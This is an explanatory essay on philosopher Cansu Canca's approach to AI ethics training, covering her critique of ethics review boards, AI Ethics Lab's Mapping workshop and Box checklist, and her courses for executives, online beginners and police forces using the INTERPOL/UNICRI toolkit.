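# Cansu Canca's AI ethics training for developers, students and practitioners

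## Why does Canca want developers trained in ethics, and what does she leave to ethicists?

Cansu Canca is a philosopher from Istanbul who trains people to recognise and reason about the ethical problems that arise in building or using artificial intelligence (AI). Her field is applied ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what to do in particular practical cases. According to her Northeastern University profile, she spent more than a decade in bioethics, working on topics such as resource allocation and research on human subjects, with posts at the University of Hong Kong's medical school, several Harvard schools and the World Health Organization. She told Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast, in 2023 that she began moving into AI in about 2016, when her medical school had many health technologies that used it. The bioethicists there studied the patient's and physician's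 sides but not the value judgements inside the software. In Northeastern University's *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI?* she recalls searching for a group of philosophers who worked on this with industry and finding none, so she founded AI Ethics Lab, a consulting and research organisation. It became active in 2017, according to AI Ethics Lab's *About*. She now also directs the Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI. "Responsible AI" is industry's usual term for building ethical and legal safeguards into how an organisation makes and uses AI.

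Canca thinks developers should learn to notice ethical problems as they work, and ethicists should help them with the hard ones. "Embedded ethics" often means having an ethicist work inside a development team during a project, but it can also mean teaching ethics within computer science courses, and either can be done without the other. Canca proposes that companies use embedded ethicists and also train their current developers.

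### The case against principles and review boards

Canca makes her argument most fully in *A New Model for AI Ethics in R&D*, which Forbes published on 27 March 2019. The article begins with biomedical research. After the abuses of the Second World War, and others that continued into the 1970s, the field adopted a short list of ethical principles and set up review boards to apply them. By 2019 technology companies, professional societies and universities were drafting principles for AI and appointing their own ethics boards, and Canca thought they were copying the biomedical model directly. As evidence she cited AI4People, a group that had reviewed 47 proposed principles and condensed them into five, which formed the basis of draft guidelines by the European Commission's expert group on AI. Four came from bioethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding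 harm) and justice. The fifth was explicability, roughly the principle that people should be able to understand how a system works. Canca did not count it as a separate principle, because its value lies in serving the other four.

The article mistakenly credits all four principles to the Belmont Report, a US commission's statement on research with human subjects, but Canca's argument does not depend on this. Canca (2020) corrects the error in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, which attributes three principles to the Belmont Report and the list of four to a 1979 book by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

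Canca's first complaint is that a list of principles doesn't rank them, so a board can't tell from it which should give way when two conflict. Respect for autonomy and beneficence conflict, for example, when a diagnostic tool would save lives sooner if its makers used patients' data without asking. Her second complaint is that the boards sit far from the researchers, typically allow no appeal, and aren't checked by any other authority. In Canca's view, such a board polices researchers, treating them as people who can't be trusted and putting all its effort into blocking what it thinks is unethical. Most ethical problems in AI, she adds, are everyday ones that a team has to solve under time pressure while it develops a product. She was still critical in Building AI Boston's podcast interview *The Ethical AI Puzzle with guest Cansu Canca* (2026), where she said that most companies still have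 a five-person committee that meets every two months and a one-page policy that amounts to "be good".

The missing ranking is a fault in the principles, but it is a serious problem only for a board that has nothing else to go on. A board with philosophers among its members could reason beyond the list. The lack of appeal is a fault in how institutions have designed their boards, and they could add one. Some people did want better committees. Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), published seven months after the Forbes article, recommended a review board for AI research. Its structure followed the committees that oversee biological research, with features from those for human subjects and animals, so that oversight would match the risk. Reform cannot easily fix the timing, because a team chooses its data, its model and its measure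 of success over weeks of small decisions, and no committee can sit in on all of them. This is the best part of Canca's case, and it leads to her proposal.

### What developers can learn, and where they need help

Canca calls the alternative "ethics integration", in which a company deals with ethical problems as they arise during research and development and treats researchers and ethicists as collaborators. It has three parts: training for developers, ethical analysis within projects, and company policy on recurring questions.

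Canca wants developers trained in ethics because they build the system and can often see a problem before anyone else does, while it is still easy to fix. She says they can be effective "first responders", a term from the emergency services. The comparison fits because first responders treat what they can on the spot and send for a specialist when they can't. AI Ethics Lab's *Creators*, a page that advertises the training, lists what developers should be able to do afterwards: detect an ethical problem, remove some problems before they pass to the next stage, and decide when to call an ethics expert.

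Canca thinks engineers can be good at ethics because it involves analytic, structured and systematic reasoning. Mathematically minded people already use logic, as philosophers do, and can build on it to learn ethical concepts and the analysis of values. That is plausible, but logic covers the easier half of the task. It lets a developer check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but hard ethical disputes are mostly about the premises, such as how much weight to give an earlier diagnosis against a patient's privacy. Developers must therefore rely mainly on the concepts that are new to them, and the article gives no estimate of how long these take to learn or how well a first responder must know them.

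Canca writes that developers "cannot be fully responsible since they are not experts in ethics". She thinks ethicists should share the work of catching ethical problems and take on clarifying and solving them. For example, she told Northeastern University that companies bring her a model and ask whether it is fair, but the question means nothing until someone has chosen a definition of fairness, because the definitions conflict. One requires a system to treat individuals equally, while another requires it to equalise outcomes. A developer can measure either, but choosing between them takes moral and political philosophy, and the right choice in health care may be wrong in lending. In Context's *Q&A* she added that people without a background in analytical philosophy often end up looking for a checklist to tick off so they can get back to the innovation.

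### The health coach

Canca's worked example is an AI health coach. It would continuously collect a user's health information from wearable devices, social media and a home assistant, and ask about their preferences, values, weaknesses and goals. It would then advise them on living healthily and alert them at once if something looked wrong.

A developer on this project should notice that insurers and employers would like to have the data and may not act in the user's interests, that a tool for changing behaviour might manipulate users, and that a gender or racial imbalance in the training data could lead to more errors for some groups. The developer's duty is to recognise these risks and flag them while the design can still change.

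The ethicist then works with the team to turn the worries into design decisions. They have to decide how the coach should ask for consent, so that users make an informed choice about following its guidance as well as about handing over their data, and how it should balance individual preferences against public health. The developer has flagged manipulation, and the ethicist has to work out which nudges help people who struggle to motivate themselves and which override their judgement. Canca expects both the developer and the ethicist to learn from the exchange.

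Other questions are too large for any project team, and Canca leaves them to the company. These include whether to sell the coach to an aggressive business or to an oppressive government that could use such intimate data against people, whether to work with the military and the police, and whether to publish research that others could use to do harm. She thinks an ethics team of ethicists and people from other departments should write the policy that guides both the projects and the leadership. She also thinks many of these questions have more than one right answer, so the policy is partly meant to keep the company consistent.

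In her 2020 paper, Canca writes that even after a full ethics analysis of a project, no single argument may be strongest. The organisation then has to choose among equally permissible options according to its own stated priorities. This makes her model more like the one she attacks. She faulted boards because nothing ranks their principles, but in the hardest cases her own model leaves the ranking to the company. By then, however, an ethicist has ruled out the options that do not stand up to argument, which a bare list of principles could not do.

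### Training as one service among four

The Lab markets this approach as the PiE model, short for "Puzzle-solving in Ethics". AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* dates it to 2018, a year before the Forbes article. The name reflects how Canca responds to sceptical researchers. She told Building AI Boston that some of them ask why they need to talk to her when they are already responsible people. She answers that it isn't personal, and that often nobody, including the ethicist, yet knows the right thing to do, so they have to work it out together. The Lab also wants equal attention given to ethical opportunities, meaning good that a product could do but doesn't yet.

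The model keeps training, analysis and policy (which the Lab calls "strategy") and adds a "roadmap", an assessment of which of these services a client needs. The Lab's services page, also titled *The PiE Model*, describes these services in more detail. Under strategy, the Lab helps a client write procedures, appoint and train ethics staff, record past decisions as precedents, and set up an ethics strategy board. Every analysis includes an evaluation with the Box, the Lab's checklist for identifying a product's ethical risks and opportunities. Clients can add problem-solving sessions with ethicists, mentoring, or sessions on handing a system over to the people who will use it. The training consists of interactive workshops, seminars on particular sectors and technologies, and structured discussions.

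In 2019, "first responder" meant developers. The Lab now also applies the term to managers and to "deployers", the people who put a finished system to use. The original reason does not apply to them in the same way. A hospital manager who buys a diagnostic system has not built it and may know little about its training data, but is well placed to see how staff come to rely on it. Training for such people has to cover different problems, and the Lab promises to customise it.

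Northeastern University says its institute's Responsible AI framework is now based on the PiE model, so the approach is used beyond the Lab. However, all of these pages come from organisations that offer the services, and AI Ethics Lab introduces the Forbes article as an account of its own approach. These sources are good evidence of what Canca proposes, but they provide little evidence that it works.

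### If boards fail, does training succeed?

If Canca is right about boards, AI companies need something else or something more, but training is only one candidate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* independently supports her diagnosis, judging the current role, scope and function of most academic and corporate research ethics committees insufficient for AI research. But a committee with a wider remit would address that criticism as well as a workshop would. The Forbes article mentions that Google reportedly runs ethics training and a speaker series for its employees, which shows another company's interest in the idea, but it cites no measured results from training. A systematic review, *AI ethics education*, also reports a gap in rigorous assessment of what students learn.

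A review board can also stop a project, which a well-trained developer cannot do. The history in Canca's own article shows why biomedicine needed that power. Researchers had done terrible things, and outsiders had to be able to say no. An ethicist employed by the company is in a weaker position. Part of Canca's reply is that business interests and ethics seldom conflict. For example, she told Building AI Boston that a bank whose lending system overlooks qualified women is losing good customers. Yet she also told Context that most companies still treat ethics almost as a branch of public relations, and that they hire and fire ethics staff in response to regulation and the market. If so, an employee's objection will carry the least weight in the few cases where ethics and business do conflict.

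Canca still sees a role for ethics boards. The Forbes article ends by saying that AI ethics needs "more than merely establishing an ethics board", which is milder than the title of a talk she gave at Oxford the same November, listed by AI Ethics Lab as "IRBs for AI: An Unintelligent Choice" (IRBs, or institutional review boards, are the American committees that approve research on human subjects). In August 2022, Northeastern launched an advisory board of more than 40 experts with Canca as co-chair, as Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* (2022) reported. Companies bring it questions, and a small group of members with the right expertise works on each case. "This is not a review board or a compliance board", she said in Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*. The distinction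 is fair, because the board only advises. But it is an outside group that companies consult on request, so it cannot help with daily decisions, and companies can avoid unwelcome advice by not consulting it.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Sharing the work among developers, ethicists and managers raises what philosophers call the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them to account. The podcast host Blackman discusses this problem with the philosopher Fabio Tollon in the episode *Who is Responsible for AI Agents?* According to the episode's summary, traditional theories hold that people are to blame only for what they understand and control. On that view, training that helps developers understand the risks better also gives them a larger share of the blame, without giving them any more control over what the company releases.

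In Becker's Hospital Review's *In healthcare, ethical AI is a life-or-death issue*, an interviewer asked Canca whether responsibility lies with developers, researchers or healthcare providers. "All and more", she replied, and gave each a task. Developers can spot problems in data and models. Researchers and healthcare providers should treat AI as an extension of the research ethics and medical ethics that already bind them. Ethicists analyse the issues and advise everyone else. This division of labour is sensible before anything has gone wrong, but it does not settle who is responsible afterwards if, say, the health coach's developer flagged a manipulative reminder, the ethicist judged it acceptable and a manager shipped it.

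Canca knows that the chain of command matters. The Institute for Experiential AI's *Setting a Foundation for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (2024) summarises a talk in which she described a case at the insurer United Healthcare, where staff stood between an AI system's recommendations and the patients. By her account, they overrode physicians' advice and faced penalties if they departed from the AI's recommendations. An ethics course would not have helped them much. The remedy lies in the company policy part of her model, where the Lab's strategy service, which is not included in the training, would have a client name its ethics officers and record its decisions.

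Canca told Building AI Boston that ethicists working under time pressure will still sometimes be wrong, and that they should publish their approach, watch the results, let others correct them and try again. This can help an organisation learn from its errors, but a user harmed by one is also owed an explanation from a specific person, and Canca's model leaves each company to decide who that is.

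## How did AI Ethics Lab's workshops and tools teach ethical reasoning?

AI Ethics Lab's workshops, seminars and discussions are meant to prepare developers, managers and deployers to handle ethical questions in their own work. According to the Lab's *AI Ethics Training*, participants should learn to understand and apply the main ethical frameworks, recognise the kinds of ethical issue that AI raises and which of them matter in their own sector, detect and deal with risks, and connect these skills with their existing expertise. The Lab states these aims for the whole programme and does not say which session teaches what, though seminars seem suited to learning about a sector and workshops to practising on a case.

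AI Ethics Lab's *Boston, Re-Work Deep Learning Summit*, a list of events going back to January 2018, includes a workshop on transport. The Lab thought it important to ask how self-driving cars would affect city planning, disadvantaged areas and jobs, including those in roadside restaurants. It considered this more important than the focus of most discussion at the time, which was whether a car that is bound to crash should kill its passengers or pedestrians. At a discussion session that July, the Harvard law professor Holger Spamann talked with participants about what it means for a company to stay within the law and still act wrongly.

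At a Boston conference in May 2019, groups of participants worked on different stages of a product in development. They had to identify the ethical concerns at their stage, work out which values conflicted, and design safeguards. This was close to the job Canca gives a "first responder", because the exercise tied each problem to a point in the project when a team could still address it.

### The Mapping

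One of the Lab's workshops, the Mapping, is a game that participants play on the floor. Canca developed it with Laura Haaber Ihle, a philosopher at Harvard and the Lab. Ihle also designed training for practitioners that draws on games and design methods, according to AI Ethics Lab's *Laura Haaber Ihle*.

AI Ethics Lab's *The Mapping* describes a structured method for solving ethical questions in technology design. Players of the game work together, test their ideas and move gradually towards a solution that is ethically justifiable and technically feasible. The structure is meant to stop them from settling the question by intuition. The two-hour, one-day and three-day versions differ in detail and in the time spent on technical solutions. The Lab's public descriptions leave out the rules, including what the floor shows, how players move and what ends the game.

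The Lab gives the order of work for one case, which it used in the Boston area, Istanbul and London between May and September 2018. The case concerned Google Images searches for "CEO" or "professor", which showed overwhelmingly white men, well beyond the real imbalance in those jobs. For a public session in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the Lab invited anyone interested, with no prior knowledge required, and especially encouraged AI practitioners and people from philosophy, computer science, design, law and psychology. Participants would first set out the problem and its underlying principles, then propose solutions, and finally check how well those solutions held up in related cases, such as the answers of voice assistants.

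Canca later built an essay on the workshop. It is her own reasoning and not a record of what players said, but it shows why the case needs so much setting out before anyone tries to solve it. In Canca's *Did You Find It on the Internet?*, women hold 42% of tenured and tenure-track university posts in the United States, but in May 2021 they appeared in only about 20–22% of the images for "professor", up from 10–15% earlier. Almost everyone would agree that this is wrong. It is harder to say what the right figure would be, and Canca tries three common values in turn:

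- **Accuracy** would have the images match the real share of women. Someone must then decide whether to use the local or the global share, and whether the images should also match the real mix of races, ages and social backgrounds.
- **Equality** could mean showing as many women as men. If it also means showing every combination of race, age, ability and background equally often, the results may no longer be useful to the person searching.
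- **Agency** suggests leaving the choice to users. Canca does not think that clicks express an informed choice, so ranking images by clicks won't do. Offering settings is better, but most people keep the default, and someone still has to choose it.

She concludes that such values help people formulate the problem, but that solving it requires a deeper analysis of the trade-offs. The difficulty extends beyond gender. Beside its account of the Mapping, RE•WORK, which organised the London conference, asked whether a search for "John Smith" should bring up a famous professor or a list of other John Smiths.

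In the last stage of the exercise, players try their solution on related cases, which guards against the common failure of fixing one example but not the underlying problem. Canca recounts that in 2019 the picture in Wikipedia's entry for "professor" changed to one of the novelist Toni Morrison, a black woman, who then became Google's top image result. By May 2021 the entry showed Einstein. Later, researchers at the University of Washington found that a search for "CEO" returned men and women in line with current statistics, but that adding "United States" to the search returned fewer women. Someone had apparently fixed only the famous example. Players who tested their solution on other searches would have had a good chance of noticing the remaining problem.

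### Which principles can give way?

In the search case, each value supports a different ranking. Canca's article *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* gives developers a way to judge how serious such a conflict is. It appeared in December 2020 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. By then, organisations had issued more than 100 sets of AI principles. Canca's team had collected and sorted them, and found that many mixed two kinds of principle without explaining how they were related.

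Core principles protect things that are valuable for their own sake. Canca uses three: respect for autonomy, justice, and beneficence, which here includes avoiding harm. Instrumental principles matter because they help protect the same things. Transparency is instrumental, she argues, because people want it in order to understand and check the systems that affect them, which serves autonomy and justice. Accountability serves justice by establishing who is responsible, and it deters people from causing harm.

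When Canca sorted the published principles under three core principles, about 25–30% concerned autonomy, 32–34% harm and benefit, and 36–41% justice. She infers that organisations give the three similar weight. But the figures only measure how often each kind of principle appears. A company can list privacy and fairness once each and still give one far more weight when they conflict.

The distinction is useful because a team can replace one instrumental principle with another, as long as the core principles stay protected. Canca's example is explainability, people's ability to understand how a system reaches its results. Explainability is crucial when an AI system helps a judge set bail, because the judge and the defendant need it to engage with the system's assessment, and it makes errors and bias easier to find. When an AI system manages a car's energy use, drivers can do without explainability.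 They need to know what the system does and whether it is safe, and the developers can prevent harm by testing it rigorously. If explainability would make the system less accurate or less safe, the team should not prioritize it.

Canca's claim that instrumental principles are "interchangeable" is too strong, as her own example shows. Rigorous testing can replace explanation in the car, but not in the courtroom, where a system that is right on average could still be wrong about a particular defendant, who needs a way to challenge it. A substitute has to protect the same core principle for the same people. Sorting principles into core and instrumental is also a philosophical position. Anyone who values privacy for its own sake would make it a core principle, and would then find more real dilemmas than Canca does.

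AI Ethics Lab's *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles* (2020) teaches the method with Google Duplex, a 2018 system that made phone calls, for example to book appointments, in speech as natural as Google could make it. The exercise has three steps:

1. The reader sorts Google's own seven AI principles under the three core ones. Only one of them, on privacy, falls under autonomy.
2. The reader uses Google's principles to list the concerns that Duplex raises. These include the privacy of both people on the call, scams and impersonation, and whether the system can understand different kinds of speech. The benefits belong on the list too, such as help for people who have trouble speaking.
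3. The reader checks whether the core principles need anything that Google's list lacks. Autonomy turns out to need transparency, so that people know they are talking to a machine, and protection from deception. Avoiding harm turns out to include avoiding damage to social trust.

Deception caused the public outrage over Duplex. The Lab calls Google's mistake "completely avoidable", which is easy to say two years later, when everyone knows what to look for. The exercise does show how a company can follow its own list carefully and still miss the main problem, because the list lacks a question that a core principle should have prompted.

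### The Box and the hiring algorithm

In June 2020 the Lab turned this method into an online form called the Box. Its manual, *What is the Box?*, explains the form with an imaginary hiring algorithm. The table shows the scores the manual discusses and how the Box arranges its principles.

| Core principle | Instrumental principles in the Box | Scores for the hiring algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Human control, transparency, explainability, information, agency, consent, privacy | Low on transparency, explainability and human control |
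| Avoiding harm and doing good | Accuracy, reliability, security, safety, well-being, impact, efficiency | Average on well-being and impact |
| Justice | Distribution of burdens and benefits, equality, non-discrimination, protecting the vulnerable, accountability, contestability (whether people can challenge a decision) | Low |

The user opens each core principle to see the instrumental principles under it and a set of questions that explain them. If a principle doesn't apply to the product, the user switches it off with a "not applicable" button. For the others, the user moves a slider along a scale from none through low and medium to high.

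The instructions are inconsistent about what the slider measures. The manual has users rate how strongly each principle "applies" to the technology, while AI Ethics Lab's *Big picture testing*, a page with the tool itself, has them rate how well the technology adheres to it. A hiring system that discriminates would get a high rating for non-discrimination under the manual's wording and a low one under the page's. The worked example makes sense only if the slider measures adherence.

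In the example, a team is building an algorithm for a large technology firm that is more than 20 years old. The algorithm will score CVs, and the human resources department will read only those that pass a threshold. The team decides to train it on the firm's past hiring data. The team knows that men have always dominated the firm's leadership, so it hides each applicant's gender from the algorithm.

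The algorithm scores low on transparency, explainability and human control because neither the applicants nor the human resources staff can see how it works or what its limits are. It gets average scores on well-being and impact because it might do some good overall. It scores low on justice because the historical data are probably biased against women and the firm has no procedure for appeals or accountability.

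The team masked gender to reduce the risk of bias, but the Lab says this is unlikely to be enough. The manual doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a CV can reveal gender in other ways, such as through a women's college or a career break, and an algorithm that learns from past decisions can learn to mark these down. A developer who asked only whether gender had been removed could have missed this problem, but a team using the Box also has to ask about the algorithm's results.

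The firm could address some of the low scores by telling applicants how the system works, setting up an appeal, and having a person read a sample of the rejected CVs. But the team can't tell from the scores how far to correct for past bias, what a fair shortlist would look like, or whether the firm should use the algorithm at all. The manual gives no pass mark and no way to add the scores up, so an average score for well-being does not cancel out a low one for justice. Two careful people could also rate the same product differently. The Lab describes the result as "only the start of an ethics analysis", after which the team has to judge how complex the problem is and whether it needs technical, design or ethics experts.

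### When should a team call an ethicist?

Canca gives developers a rule for handling conflicts between principles. If only instrumental principles conflict, the team can look for a substitute and carry on. If core principles conflict, the team can't simply ignore one for the sake of another. It then faces a real dilemma and should bring in an ethics expert.

Her example, written in spring 2020 as COVID-19 was spreading, is a version of the diagnostic tool for a dangerous and highly contagious disease. The tool could save lives sooner if the scientists building it used patients' data without asking. Waiting for everyone's consent would cause more infections, but the scientists cannot completely anonymise the data they need.

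The case also shows how a developer might apply the rule, which Canca doesn't spell out. The Box lists consent, privacy and accuracy as instrumental principles, so the team can first try to settle the conflict itself by looking for substitutes. Full anonymisation might have protected people without requiring their consent, but it isn't possible here. Once the team runs out of substitutes, it can protect autonomy only by letting more people fall ill, which is a conflict between core principles. The same reasoning applies to the image search case. The Box places accuracy under avoiding harm and doing good, equality under justice, and agency under autonomy, so a search company that cannot satisfy all three also faces a conflict between core principles and should ask for help.

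The rule misses some hard cases, though, because a conflict can also arise within a single core principle. Canca notes that justice covers several competing claims, including equal treatment, equal opportunity and protection of the worst off. A bank choosing between two definitions of fairness for its lending system faces a conflict within justice. Under the rule, it doesn't need an expert, yet Canca has said elsewhere that this choice takes moral and political philosophy. Developers would do better with a broader rule under which they also consult an ethicist when they cannot agree on what a core principle requires.

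Canca expects the expert to do more than weigh the principles again, because she thinks principles give only a list of considerations, while ethical theories offer a complete way of reaching a decision. According to the Lab's guide, principles summarise the main ideas of rival moral theories, so they carry over the theories' disagreements without resolving them. But an ethicist who turns to the theories faces the same disagreements. In the diagnostic case, a theory that aims to minimise total suffering would favour using the data at once, and one that puts individual rights first might forbid it. The expert can show what each option assumes, but Canca accepts that the organisation may still have to choose.

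### Canca's view of checklists

Canca complained to Context about people who look for a checklist to tick off, and AI Ethics Lab says on its website that it doesn't spend its time on "debates, rules, codes, and approvals". Yet in her 2020 article she promises to turn vague principles into "an operational checklist to guide practice", and she calls the Box a "simplified checklist".

These statements are compatible if Canca approves of using a checklist to find problems but objects to stopping once it is complete. In the article she recommends the Box for "basic ethics analyses", says that using principles keeps a team from overlooking a crucial concern, and insists that they cannot solve complex cases. The Lab's guide gives principles a similarly modest role in training, as a help to practitioners with simple cases. This reading is an inference from remarks she made years apart, and she didn't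 mention the Box to Context.

The design of the Box partly supports her distinction. A team answers yes or no on a compliance form, while on the Box's sliders it rates how well its product does, which is harder to do without thinking. But a team in a hurry could still use the Box as a compliance form, because it rates its own product, it can switch off an awkward principle as "not applicable", and the manual has no instruction to write down reasons.

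The sliders also measure each principle separately, so they don't show when two principles conflict. Canca says the Box helps developers recognise when core principles clash, but they have to work that out by asking how changing the design would affect the other scores. A team building the diagnostic system might give it a high score for accuracy and a low one for consent, and conclude that it should improve the consent form. Its members would need some training to realise that waiting for consent would leave more people infected, and that they should call an ethicist.

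## Whom has Canca taught since joining Northeastern, and what?

Canca initially proposed ethics training for developers. At Northeastern, most of her documented teaching has been for people who buy, manage or use AI systems, including executives and police chiefs, and for beginners taking an online course.

Canca was at Northeastern by August 2022, when Kelly's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* listed her as research associate professor and ethics lead at the Institute for Experiential AI. CERN's undated biography, *Canca, Cansu*, says she co-leads the institute's Responsible AI practice. By October 2023 she was its director, according to Northeastern University's *Why responsible AI is important to the future of business*. She held both the directorship and her professorship in philosophy and religion in July 2024, when Northeastern University (2024) reported that Mozilla had included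 her in its Rise25 awards.

Northeastern University's *Ready to Deploy AI Responsibly?* lists five services that the Responsible AI Practice sells. It assesses how well a client governs its AI, helps the client improve that governance, analyses particular products, trains staff and gives advice, partly through the ethics advisory board. The first four closely match the services in AI Ethics Lab's PiE model, so training is again one part of a larger package. The institute also embeds ethicists in its own projects. Eugene Tunik, its director of AI and health, told Northeastern University in 2023 that the division approached every project with an AI ethicist on the team.

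### Executives

Canca led a two-day course on the Boston campus for people who run companies or hope to. The teaching team included the ethicists Laura Haaber Ihle, who helped create the Mapping, and Matthew Sample, as well as AI researchers and a chief executive, according to Northeastern University's *Why it’s important for business executives to lead the way*.

Canca said that leaders must champion responsible AI because "without them, it's just not going to stick". Her own model helps explain why, since a developer acting as a first responder needs an ethicist to call, and developers seldom have the authority to hire one or to delay a release while they talk. In the United Healthcare case, for example, only managers could have removed the penalties that staff faced.

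The brochure for an edition in Oakland, California, Responsible AI Practice's *Responsible AI for Leaders*, invites executives, managers, ethics and data officers, heads of product and research teams, and directors of start-up incubators. It sets out seven sessions:

| Session | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Industry | Why companies talk about responsible AI, with notable cases and recent developments |
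| 2. Strategy and governance | What responsible AI is and what a workable strategy for it contains |
| 3. Workflow and tools | Checks to build into a project, such as bias audits, wider technical audits and dashboards |
| 4. Regulation | Relevant laws in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, their limits, and how compliance differs from ethics |
| 5. Principles | How to write principles that guide decisions |
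| 6. Staffing | Which roles a company needs, whom to hire, and how much training different employees need |
| 7. Leadership | How responsible AI fits into the business, and what future scenarios would require |

The sessions on tools and principles overlap with what the Lab taught developers, but the rest of the course is about running an organisation. In the hiring algorithm example from the Box's manual, a developer has to notice that the firm's past hiring data probably favour men. An executive has to work out who audits the algorithm, what the law requires, who hears a rejected applicant's appeal, and whether the firm has anyone qualified to do these jobs. The staffing session may matter most to Canca's original plan, because the people attending it decide whether their developers get any ethics training.

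The brochure lists lectures, group work and case studies, but no test or assignment. It also says leaders "cannot build trust without a comprehensive responsible AI strategy", and the Practice sells such strategies. The advice may be sound, but the course also advertises the Practice's other services.

Some of the Boston teaching was about buying AI. Steve Johnson, a senior fellow at the institute whose company uses AI to help health care providers with data entry, taught five rules:

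1. Don't believe a vendor who says the product just works. If it is 99% accurate, find out about the other 1%.
2. Replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "software", and examine the product as you would any other software.
3. Keep verifying that the system works.
4. Check that the vendor gives users a way to see how competent the system is at a particular task.
5. Ask how the system learns from its results and from people's corrections.

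The first rule is useful because a small error rate can hide many mistakes. A system that processes 100,000 records with 99% accuracy gets about 1,000 wrong. The second rule protects buyers from hype, but on its own it could mislead them, because a system that learns from data can fail on cases unlike its training data even when its code has no bugs. The rules on continual checking and learning from corrections partly address this problem.

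One participant, Andrew Grover, chief risk officer at Bangor Savings Bank, found the event helpful and Johnson's rules easy to follow. He said he kept quoting the film *Jurassic Park* on whether people should do something just because they can. This is one satisfied participant's account, which the university that ran the course chose to publish, and it doesn't show whether the bank later changed how it chose or checked its AI systems.

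Canca has also worked with leaders who already knew the field. On 17 October 2023 she and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the institute's director of research, were due to lead an invitation-only workshop for more than 40 executives, academics and policy makers. Its aim was to define the essential parts of a responsible AI framework and the field's "grand challenges", so participants would help develop the material as well as learn it.

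### Beginners online

Canca is the only named instructor of Northeastern University's Coursera course *Ethics and Governance in the Age of Generative AI*. The course is for beginners and takes about 30 hours over three weeks. The Practice recommends it to people who want to learn how to develop or use AI responsibly.

The course has six modules. The first introduces the ethical and technical questions, and the second covers the history, benefits and misuse of generative AI. The third explains neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind these systems, and how generative AI differs from predictive AI, which estimates things such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The fourth is about bias in data and ways to measure a model's quality and fairness. The fifth covers the stages of a model's development and where responsible AI practices fit in. The sixth is about the social effects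 of new technologies and the myths about them. The course introduction also lists a final part on strategy and governance, but the later module descriptions don't include it.

The online course teaches beginners enough about the technology to follow the ethics, which is close to the reverse of Canca's 2019 proposal to teach ethics to people who already understood the technology. Someone who finishes the course should understand what a fairness metric is. They would still need moral and political philosophy to choose between two such metrics, and the module descriptions don't mention moral theories.

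Students on the course do more assessed work than the executive brochure describes. The course has 24 assignments, 24 videos, 24 readings, six discussion prompts and one exercise that students mark for each other. The listing showed 1,196 learners on 23 June 2026, but not how many had finished or what marks they got.

### Police forces

Canca's police training uses the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement. INTERPOL and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) published it in June 2023 with European Union funding. INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* describes it as seven documents and a user guide, mainly for staff of local, regional and national police forces. The two organisations released a revised version in March 2024 (INTERPOL, *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices*, 2024).

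Canca said in Northeastern University's *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* that the training starts by asking a police force, "do you need AI?" Every new tool adds a risk, she said, so the force should know what it wants the tool for. The same question appears in the written material. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Roadmap* (2024) advises police chiefs and senior managers to begin by critically assessing whether they need a particular system. The exercises for project teams in INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024) include asking whether a simpler, cheaper or less risky method would achieve the same goal.

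A police force that needs AI may still not be ready for it. Canca said that a force that can't keep data safe, protect privacy or check for bias should avoid ambitious projects and build its "ethics muscles" slowly. This advice still allows such a force to start small with AI. INTERPOL says that it "embraces and encourages" the use of AI in police work, and Northeastern gives no example of a force that answered no to Canca's question. The training may therefore influence how police forces adopt AI more than whether they do.

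Officers learn about the risks of even routine tools, such as those that transcribe body-camera footage, read blurred number plates or plan patrols. Canca's most important point is that police should know how likely a tool is to fail, and where. For example, police have historically patrolled some districts more heavily than others and so have recorded more offences there. A patrol-planning system that learns from those records will send more patrols to the same districts, and the patrols will record more offences for the next round of data. Canca wants police to ask whether other data could correct the picture and whether they are using the tool for the right purpose. An area that the system picks out may need social workers or mental health professionals more than patrols.

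The toolkit's ethical framework resembles Canca's earlier work. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) separates core from instrumental principles, as the Box does, and lets police replace one instrumental principle with another, as Canca proposed in 2020. Its principles of minimising harm, human autonomy and fairness correspond roughly to her three core principles. The toolkit adds lawfulness, which underpins all the others, and good governance. Good governance is an odd core principle by Canca's definition, because people value traceable decisions and clear responsibility mainly for the harm and unfairness they prevent.

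Lawfulness gets the most detailed worked example. A police unit wants to buy a system that scans the devices it confiscates in child sexual abuse investigations and flags conversations that may contain evidence. The unit works through five steps:

1. **Identify the rights at stake.** The system would probably intrude on the privacy of the suspect, of everyone the suspect exchanged messages with, and of the victims.
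2. **Find the legal basis.** If the law provides no clear one, the unit should not buy or use the system.
3. **Check the goal.** Protecting children and catching offenders is legitimate. Trying out the software for its own sake is not.
4. **Check that the intrusion is necessary.** The unit must keep asking this during use, and stop scanning once the investigation closes.
5. **Check that the intrusion is proportionate.** The unit should prefer a system that protects privacy better, if one exists. It must also weigh what could go wrong, for instance if the system stored children's names insecurely.

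This is more definite than anything in the Box, because a missing legal basis is enough to end the project. However, the test is only as strict as the country's law, so a force could easily pass the second step where wide surveillance is legal. The toolkit guards against this by counting international human rights as part of lawfulness, but it cannot make a government respect them.

The workbook also improves on the Box by having users record their reasons. A team answers written questions about each principle, with help from experts in fields such as law and ethics. If possible, different people should then judge whether the project satisfies each principle and justify their conclusion. A manager decides whether to proceed, stop or make improvements, and signs the form. These people may all work for the same police force, so the record is most useful if an outsider can later read it.

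The advice for chiefs covers matters that no officer could settle alone. Chiefs should set measures of success for a system and be ready to suspend or retire it if it falls short, if the law changes or if the public objects. They should also set up an oversight committee. Canca has criticised ethics boards, but this committee is one part of a larger programme of training, staffing and risk management.

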